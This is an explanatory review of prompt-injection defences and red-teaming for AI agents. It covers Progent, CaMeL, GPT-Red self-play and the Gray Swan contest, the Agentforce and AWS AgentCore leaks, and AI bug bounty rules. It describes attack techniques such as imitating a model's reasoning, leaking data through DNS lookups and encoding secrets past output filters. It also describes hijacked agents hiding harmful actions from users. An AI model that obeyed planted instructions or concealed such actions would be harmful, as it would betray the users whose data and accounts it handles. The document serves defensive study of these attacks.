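Fixed rules would hinder tasks whose later steps the user hasn't spelled out. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on Alice's to-do list. The agent reads the list and finds that it has to summarise some emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. It now needs permission to use Slack, but the model that proposes the new rule allowing this has read text that an attacker could have written.

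Progent deals with this by comparing the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old rules P allow, and A(P′) is the set that the new rules P′ allow, the system accepts the change automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow anything that the old ones forbade. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this the same way every time. A change that would add permissions needs approval, from a person or under a setting someone chose in advance. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo experiments added permissions.

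Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each addition, the rate was zero.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes writing rules by hand, and that a planted instruction could cause an update that loosens the rules. The approval step guards against bad updates if the approver reads them. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, or one that affects only what the agent writes. For example, an attacker might steer a shopping agent towards one of several acceptable products. In the out-of-office example, the planted email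 might still change the wording of the reply.

### Were the attackers strong enough?

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent against an attack designed to get past it. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Their attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, in the hope that the model proposing rule changes would allow it. They ran each test three times on a small open model with seven billion parameters.

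| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which is a sign that it was weak, because an attacker who can adapt can always go back to the standard version where it works better. Choosing the better of the two in each setting would have given an average of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, much as the contestants' innocent-looking emails rarely took control of the assistant. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

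They also wrote a single template by hand and did not revise it when it failed, so the test had no real loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating attacks. The office setting adds little evidence, because the small model ignored those attacks even without a defence. Progent held up in the other two settings, and Shi and colleagues had reported similarly low attack success rates when they attacked their own system on a stronger model. But nobody has yet attacked it with anything like the effort that broke the earlier twelve defences. Narisetty and colleagues themselves propose an obvious next step, which is an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions.

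Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a much more persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing. They hid three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's standing instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and carried the five best into the next round. They compared nine set-ups, from no protection to every defence combined.

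Most of the defences looked strong in the first 25 rounds. A version of the sandwich defence, with security rules at both ends of the instructions, leaked at most a fragment in those rounds but broke down almost completely in round 277. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds. Only the two set-ups with output filtering held. In these, ordinary code blocked any response containing text from the hidden instructions, and Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

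That zero is weak evidence that the defence works. The program that counted leaks also searched for exact text from the instructions, so the filter had already blocked nearly anything it would have counted. If the model had spelled out the token one character at a time, or put it into a simple code, the filter could have let it through and the counting program could have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the counting program miss encoded and reworded leaks. The attacking model also chose its next prompts using the same score, so an encoded leak would have earned no points and the score would not have steered it towards more attacks of that kind.

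The experiment shows that an exact-match filter reliably blocks exact matches, whatever the attacker says to the model, and that a short test can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the attacker was the chatbot's own user and was trying to extract text. A filter that searches replies for a password would not have stopped the resignation letter, which contained no secret.

### What a credible test has to state

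A test can show that a defence is broken, but it can't prove the defence secure. Nasr and colleagues say that the best a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. So readers need to be able to judge how hard the tester tried.

A test report should begin with what the attacker knew. MELON's figures differ by 19 percentage points depending on whether the attacker had its description. In the DeepMind study, a swarm running on Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Argon within 150 queries when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but succeeded in 8% of scenarios when the swarm could read it. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tell their automated attacker exactly what the user will ask, which they call deliberately permissive because few real attackers would know this. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but as they warn, the resulting success rates don't estimate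 the risk in everyday use.

The budget has to include the number of attempts and whether failures have any consequences for the attacker. Hofer and colleagues found that their best attack on GPT-5 worked in about 5% of individual attempts, but across four separate runs it broke 30% of the tasks at least once. Comparing attackers by attempts alone can be unfair, because some need training that takes a lot of computing before they send anything. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compare attackers that have used the same amount of computing.

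Strength is harder to measure. Hofer and colleagues ran one attack twice, changing only the model that wrote the planted text. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of attempts when GPT-5-mini wrote the text and in 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote it. Safety training was part of the difficulty, because models that have it sometimes refuse to write attacks. In early runs with GPT-5-mini, 37% of the searches that found no working attack ended with an empty text. Occasionally the planted text warned the target not to trust it. A tester who overlooked these failures would wrongly count them as attacks the defence had resisted.

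Attacks made for one model can also be poor tests of another. Hofer and colleagues tested stronger models from other companies with texts that a gradient method had developed against a small open model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed fewer than 2% of them. A company that tested its own agent with such texts would learn little about an attacker who could query that agent directly.

A strong attacker may still use only a narrow range of techniques. A search that rewards only success tends to repeat whatever worked last time, and may never try the technique the target is most vulnerable to. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, disguising planted text as a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. Damianakis and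 Psounis recommend publishing the range of techniques that succeeded alongside the success rate. A varied collection of attacks is also more useful to vendors, who often train on the attacks they discover.

The report must also cover how the defence affects legitimate users, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In the LaunchSafe test, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed during attacks fell from 45% to 27% with Progent switched on, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, a much more capable model, so the drop in the LaunchSafe test may have come from poor rules written by its small model.

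The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues set theirs to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages in their calibration tests. At a 5% rate, someone who receives 100 genuine emails a day would have about five blocked, and might well turn the detector off.

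## Do the flaws found lead to lasting fixes?

Hunting for flaws in agents achieves something if an agent is noticeably harder to hijack after its vendor has dealt with a batch of reports. Vendors mostly respond by training the model on the attacks, building a detector for similar ones, or changing the harness. Some of these fixes have held up much better than others.

### Training against an automated attacker

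OpenAI built GPT-Red, the model that hijacked GPT-5.1 far more often than human testers did, largely to produce training material. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how the company trained it by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a task, such as searching a mailbox, and a defender from a pool of models.
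2. It picks a piece of outside content that the attacker may edit, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft. Eventually it submits one version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real attacker couldn't carry out.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the submitted attack in place.
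6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing everything. The software then adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, old tricks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. The full run took about as much computing power as the trial-and-error stage of training a recent GPT-5 model.

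OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red often wrote text that imitated the target model's reasoning, so that the model would mistake the attacker's text for its own. When these attacks were in chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist more than the particular attacks in its training set. They trained it on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some sets of tasks, including all agentic coding tasks. During training, its resistance rose to more than 50% on every held-out test and 89% on the best. The training evidently carries over to new attacks, though a large share of them still worked on the hardest tests.

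### What happened after the Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan runs a public contest in which outsiders attack leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on the first edition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office-style tools, coding, and operating a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

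The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, even after the organisers removed exact duplicates. This supports the view that attackers won't run out of wordings, but it doesn't show whether repairs last, because nobody repaired the models during the contest. Attackers seem to have far fewer tricks than wordings. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

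The most successful strategy was to imitate a model's own reasoning. GPT-Red also discovered this trick, and Wallace and colleagues note that another research group had found it at about the same time. Rescorla's argument against disclosure depended on p, the chance that an attacker will later find the same flaw, which is practically zero for a particular email but looks high for this trick. GPT-5.6's results suggest that a vendor can largely defeat the trick, at least in chat.

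After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. It has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model's safety tests. The plan was to design new scenarios for each edition. This keeps the contest from becoming outdated, but a lower success rate in a later edition could reflect harder scenarios or different contestants rather than safer models.

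Replaying the same attacks avoids that problem. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the contest and on two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of them and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 16%. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked.

Replays make newer models look more secure than they are, though. Most of the 2,679 attacks had succeeded against weak models, and such attacks rarely work on strong ones. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an openly available Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5. The few that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model they had originally worked on. So if a vendor replays a reported attack once and it fails, the vendor can't conclude that it has fixed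 anything.

A better test keeps the scenarios and lets the attacker write new attacks for each model. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red on a copy of the contest scenarios. The attacks' average success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 on, and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The main weakness of this result is that GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker who succeeds in a few per cent of attempts also has a good chance of eventually succeeding by trying repeatedly. Still, GPT-6 Astra later did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of Gray Swan attacks, so the improvement continued.

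### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

Retraining a large model takes time, and a vendor may want to block a new trick sooner. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 imitations that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. They then used the imitations and harmless messages to train a small model that screens what users send.

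Averaged over three target models, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the screening model had not seen more than 15-fold. If half of all attempts had worked before, about 0.2% of the familiar kind and 3% of the altered kind would work afterwards. The screening model's refusals of harmless messages barely increased.

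Another method, which needs less computation, has a language model write text patterns for a filter to match. It also did well on the familiar attacks but much worse on the altered ones, as expected of a filter that looks for particular strings. The screening model improved substantially when Peng and colleagues gave it more imitations or used a more capable model to write them.

The altered versions were quite different from the originals. For instance, one strategy hid requests in a simple cipher, and its altered version used Morse code. But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, and no attacker got to study the new filter and look for a way around it. When Nasr and colleagues let attackers study four other detectors and look for ways around them, most of the attacks got past each one. The 15-fold reduction is therefore probably a good guide to the first days after a repair,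 when most attackers are copying one another, but not to what a determined attacker can do later.

The method also works only if someone notices the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the vendor can recognise a jailbreak afterwards by examining the model's answer. But a hijacked agent may give its user an ordinary answer, as in the Gray Swan scenarios, so the vendor may never learn of the attack unless a researcher reports it.

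### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text out of the plan

Training and detectors both rely on a model to judge untrusted text. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents by pretending to be a trusted administrator. More training might make this attack succeed less often, but a harness that checked the sender's account before changing any price would have stopped it every time.

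CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to the whole job. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it extends a design of Willison's that divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the newest email from the plumber, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes a payment.
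2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program reaches the email, a separate model reads it and extracts the two values. This model can't call any tools or give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, the values and their labels, then allows or blocks it.

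An attacker could plant instructions in the email telling the reading model to write to the chief executive, but no line of the program sends such a message. The instructions could still make the model return the attacker's account number, so CaMeL needs the labels. A policy could block any payment to an account number that appears only in an email.

That policy would also block an honest plumber's first invoice unless the user approved it. Open-ended requests, such as the to-do list in the Progent example, are even harder to handle because the steps are in text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. As with Progent, a planted email can still distort a summary.

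*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a more technical weakness. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper still argues that CaMeL's checks are better than a sandbox alone. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but if it allows email, a hijacked agent can send out private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from.

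A similar system, FIDES, is meant to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) starts from a simple agent that labels its whole conversation as untrusted once a stranger's text enters it. The rules then forbid many of the agent's tools. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only when showing it would make the conversation less trusted. It therefore hides a stranger's email but shows a result that is at least as trusted as the conversation so far. According to the paper, this is as secure as hiding everything.

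### Three leaks from Agentforce

Salesforce has fixed leaks in Agentforce, its platform for sales and customer-service agents, one at a time. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, in which instructions planted in a sales lead made an agent send customer data to an outside address. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates the patches to 8 September, six weeks later. The patches stopped agents from sending output to addresses that weren't on a trusted list. The Hacker News (2025) reported that customers were also advised to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

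In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, found that attackers could again use public forms to extract data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a later flaw, SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs reported to Salesforce in June. Anyone could submit text with hidden instructions through a company's public enquiry form, which saved it to the customer database. When an agent later read the record, the instructions made it look up details such as the size of deals and leak them through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Looking up a name reveals it to whoever runs the site, so an attacker can put stolen data in the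 name. The list of trusted addresses didn't prevent this. Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August.

The record supports both sides of the argument about futility. The two attacks of 2026 came in through public forms, and Salesforce's restriction after ForcedLeak lasted about nine months before Zenity reported a way round it. But each repair removed a way for data to leave, however the attack was worded. A product has far fewer of those exits than there are possible emails, and engineers can list and test the exits.

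Zenity's researchers say the same risk exists in any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. An engineer who can't make the model ignore an outsider's instructions can still remove one of these three conditions.

### What Amazon closed and what it documented

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running other companies' agents. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) reports on an attack that Zenity published in October. Anyone who could chat with one publicly available agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their private conversations and stored keys.

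Apart from the opening message, these were familiar problems in cloud security. The credentials came from an internal service that each agent's virtual machine can query. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had warned AWS in November 2025 that the service answered simple web requests without requiring a session token, a temporary code that a program must first obtain. An attacker who could make the agent fetch a web address they chose might therefore get the agent's credentials.

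Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's sandbox for running code, which AWS had described as completely isolated, allowed DNS lookups. Another security company, BeyondTrust, had reported the same flaw eleven weeks earlier. AWS deployed a fix and then withdrew it, according to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. AWS later told BeyondTrust that it would correct the documentation instead of permanently fixing the flaw.

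AWS treated the parts of AgentCore quite differently:

| Weak point | What AWS did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials available without a session token | Required a token by default for new agents from 14 February 2026 | Harder to exploit, but owners of older agents have to change a setting |
| Default permissions too broad | Narrowed them between June and late September 2026 | Stolen credentials give access to less |
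| DNS lookups from the sandbox | Withdrew a fix and changed the documentation | Still open, so customers who need full isolation have to use a private network |
| Callers could insert tool requests of their own | Added a check on its servers by 31 July 2026 | Closed for all customers |

The last of these repairs is about as complete as possible. AWS (2026) says its servers now reject the inserted requests before they reach the agent, and customers don't have to do anything. The fix doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works the same way on every run.

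A fix to software that customers run themselves takes longer to reach everyone. In a separate notice, AWS (2026) says that version 1.6.1 of its toolkit for building agents fixes a flaw in a function that installs software packages. Developers must upgrade to get the fix, and those who have made their own version of the toolkit must patch that too.

AWS doesn't consider the attack Zenity published a vulnerability, but it changed two of the things that made the attack possible. A vendor's label for a report is therefore a poor guide to whether the report had any effect.

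### Did the reports help, or did the models just get better?

Harness repairs are usually easy to connect to a report. Both AWS notices thank the researchers who reported the flaws and describe exactly what changed. Lower attack success rates after retraining are harder to explain. A more capable model may better understand what its user wants, and so resist more attacks even if nobody has reported any. In the Google DeepMind experiments with swarms of attacking agents, the most capable target was also by far the most resistant.

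Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model in the contest with the model's score on a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to resisting attacks than its capability.

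That is plausible, but 13 models are too few to settle it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so capability could matter a great deal or not at all. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were consistently more resistant.

Wallace and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the attacks themselves matter. They trained copies of the same small model against three attackers. The first was a language model that never improved, the second could also test its attacks on the defender before submitting them, and the third learned by self-play. The copy that faced the self-play attacker became resistant fastest and ended up the most resistant. Since the copies started out identical, a difference in initial capability can't explain the result. But the experiment used only chat messages. Every copy also trained against some attacker, so the experiment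 doesn't show how much a model would gain from ordinary training alone.

The attacks in that experiment also came from GPT-Red, an automated system inside OpenAI. If GPT-Red finds more attacks than people do, OpenAI may need outside reports less. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

A vendor could measure the effect of attack training directly by training two copies of a production model in the same way, but including the reported attacks in only one copy's training data. Equally strong attackers would then adapt to each copy. Only the vendor can do this, and it would be expensive for a large model.

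Gray Swan could run a cheaper test. It could sort its winning attacks by trick, give the companies a random half of the tricks, and hold back the rest until the next models come out. Suppose attacks from each half originally succeeded on 20% of attempts, and new attacks on the next models succeeded on 4% of attempts with the shared tricks and 10% with the withheld ones. General progress would account for the fall from 20% to 10%, and the reports for the further fall to 4%. If anything, the test would understate the value of the reports, because training on one trick may also help against others. The drawback is that for several months the companies would be selling agents with weaknesses that Gray Swan knew about but had not disclosed to them.

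## What do bug bounties accept as proof?

Outside researchers often report agent hijackings through bug bounties, whose rules determine whether they get paid. The rules also influence what researchers look for, since few can afford to spend weeks on flaws that earn nothing. Companies that sell agents have to decide what to accept as proof when an engineer follows the researcher's steps and the attack fails.

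### Harm to someone other than the attacker

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI judge a prompt injection mainly by what it does to a victim. A researcher who only gets a model to obey a planted instruction usually earns nothing.

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems among the things Google won't pay for. But according to heise online's report on the launch, *Google*, the qualifying bugs include injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that makes an assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

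These accounts are consistent if Google pays for the effect of an injection and not for the injection itself, which is how Thacker would classify such cases. Google says it made the exclusions because a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants people to report those issues through its products' feedback tools, which can record the model and the context.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, has a similar rule. It doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for extracting the assistant's standing instructions. It also excludes cases where the model only appears to run code, the kind of false success that Selvi warned testers about.

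OpenAI has two public bounties, one for conventional security vulnerabilities and another, opened in March 2026, for safety problems that could cause real harm without meeting the definition of a security vulnerability. The safety bounty pays for planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

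Anthropic's public bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The policy of 7 May 2026 requires a working demonstration and enough detail to reproduce the problem. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email instead. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A planted instruction would presumably count as a fault in the code if it exposed a gap in Claude Code's permission checks, but not if it only changed the model's answer.

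Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. When it published the policy, it was working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft also doesn't usually pay for a type of vulnerability that it is already trying to fix broadly. These rules address part of Bargury's objection to reporting single prompts, because nobody can collect repeated payments for rewording one email. But researchers can't see from outside which attacks share a cause, so they may put a lot of work into a duplicate.

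A finding that leads only to a warning in the documentation earns little or nothing. Anthropic may pay $100 for one. Microsoft excluded such findings from a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty it ran for participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026. Under either rule, BeyondTrust's discovery about DNS lookups, which AWS decided to document instead of fixing, would have earned at most $100.

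### Separate programmes for jailbreaks

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gave three reasons why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other users is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a bug first, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same bug. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

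The last reason can't be decisive by itself, because it applies equally to prompt injection, which Google pays for when the attack harms someone. The difficulty of assessing harm and recognising duplicates must account for much of the difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with both difficulties by asking for something much narrower. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with its current safeguards. The jailbreak has to get detailed answers past Anthropic's classifiers, and the payment depends on how accurate and specific the answers are. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme. In July 2026 it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and it may pay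 smaller amounts for partial success.

A fixed set of questions lets the company decide in advance which answers would be dangerous. Duplicates should be easier to recognise, since there are probably far fewer universal techniques than individual wordings. The technique has to work on many questions, so one lucky answer proves little. Neither company has to promise a final fix. One of Anthropic's aims is to keep checking how well its safeguards work, and a successful jailbreak helps with that even if another will follow.

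Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for programmes of this kind in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They use the term "safeguard bypass" for getting round the protections of an AI system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should:

- define the scope clearly enough that participants know what success looks like;
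- review the system internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders;
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The agencies also want the developer to have good basic security first, because managing the reports can take a lot of work. They left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where people will use the model. The biology programmes avoid this question by choosing a subject where the model's answers would be dangerous almost anywhere.

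The top rewards vary a good deal:

| Programme | What earns the most | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | A severe, consistently reproducible problem | $7,500 |
| Google AI bounty | Changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product | $20,000, or up to $30,000 for particularly dangerous attacks |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Critical code injection, among others | $30,000 |
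| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | A universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | A universal jailbreak on biological threats | $50,000 |

The $7,500 figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that amount, a bug report must also recommend a remedy. OpenAI pays much more for conventional vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that since November, a critical vulnerability in a core product can earn a base reward of $30,000. An exceptional vulnerability can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

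A researcher who has hijacked OpenAI's agent therefore has a strong financial reason to look for an ordinary software fault behind the leak. Microsoft creates a similar incentive by paying up to $30,000 for code injection but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which interferes with what the model produces. This may be sensible, since vendors can repair the harness more reliably than the model, but it leaves fewer people looking at weaknesses that only retraining can reduce.

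### The rules at 264 AI companies

Most AI companies have far less detailed rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. It found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI.

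Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted it (71%), but only 3 of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted them (27%). These counts are so small that changes to a few policies would alter the percentages considerably, and Piao and colleagues collected the policies before OpenAI's safety bounty existed. Still, the difference fits the larger companies' preference for attacks with an outside victim.

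Vendors' reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws of any kind bear on the argument about futility. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the reported behaviour as normal for a model, five mentioned the difficulty of reproducing it, and only two said they couldn't patch it. Randomness and the lack of a fix evidently lead to some rejections, but vendors more often doubted that anything harmful had happened.

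Vendors that accept reports of AI vulnerabilities generally pay at least as much for them as for conventional ones. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Five successes in ten

OpenAI's 50% rule is unusual because it sets a numerical threshold for reproducibility. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many trials a researcher needs, which makes a large difference when the success rate is close to 50%.

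Suppose OpenAI tests each reported attack ten times and accepts it if at least five trials succeed. If the attack has a true success rate p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes is:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ˢ, for s from 5 to 10

C(10, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among ten trials. An attack that really works 40% of the time, and so should fail the test, passes about 37% of the time. An attack that works 60% of the time, and so should pass, fails about 17% of the time. With 100 trials and a requirement of 50 successes, such errors become rare:

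| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 trials | Chance of passing with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A researcher could also run several sets of ten and report only the best. With three sets, an attack with a 40% success rate would produce at least one passing set about 75% of the time. Counting every trial or having the vendor run its own trials prevents this.

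OpenAI could instead require proof that an attack's true success rate is above 50%. At the usual 95% confidence, that would take nine successes in ten trials. An attack with a true rate of 60% would reach nine only about 5% of the time, so the stricter rule would be practical only with many more trials.

### What a threshold saves

The best reason for a threshold is that it saves time in triage, the work of checking reports. Brown and Jaycox describe how Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even with a well-written report and a clear video. The staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the failure happened "about once every hundred times" and they needed to keep trying.

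If an attack works half the time, five independent tries have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. If it works 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. Even if all 300 fail, the engineer can't be certain the researcher was wrong, especially if the vendor has changed the model since the report.

Bounty staff had little time in 2026. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes. After unvalidated AI findings filled its queue, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links a freeze in one of Google's bounties to AI-generated reports too. These programmes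 mostly handle flaws in ordinary software, but a vendor that invited reports of any agent misbehaviour, however rare, could expect a similar flood. A threshold for how often the misbehaviour must recur lets staff reject many weak reports after a few tries.

A more reliable attack is also more dangerous to each person exposed to it. If two attacks reach the same number of people and do the same damage when they succeed, the vendor should first deal with the one that succeeds more often.

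The saving in staff time is getting smaller, though. A program can repeat an attack 300 times overnight and flag the apparent successes for a person to check. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. To deal with a low success rate, a vendor with such tools mainly needs computing time and a reliable way to judge each attempt.

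### What a threshold leaves out

tianpan.co objects that a 50% rule would exclude most real findings about AI systems. Its example is an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and is vulnerable to an attack that moves money 8% of the time. The post puts the damage at 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day.

That figure assumes that an attacker has planted an instruction in the material that each of the million calls processes. If only one call in a thousand processes a planted instruction, the attack causes 80 transfers a day. That would still be a disaster for a payment service, but OpenAI's rule would exclude the attack.

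The trouble is that harm depends on more than the success rate. Roughly:

expected harm = people exposed × success rate × damage per success

An email that works 8% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents would compromise 800 of them. An attack that works 60% of the time but requires a setting that only 100 people use would compromise 60. If the damage per victim is the same, the first attack is more than 13 times as harmful, but only the second meets the threshold.

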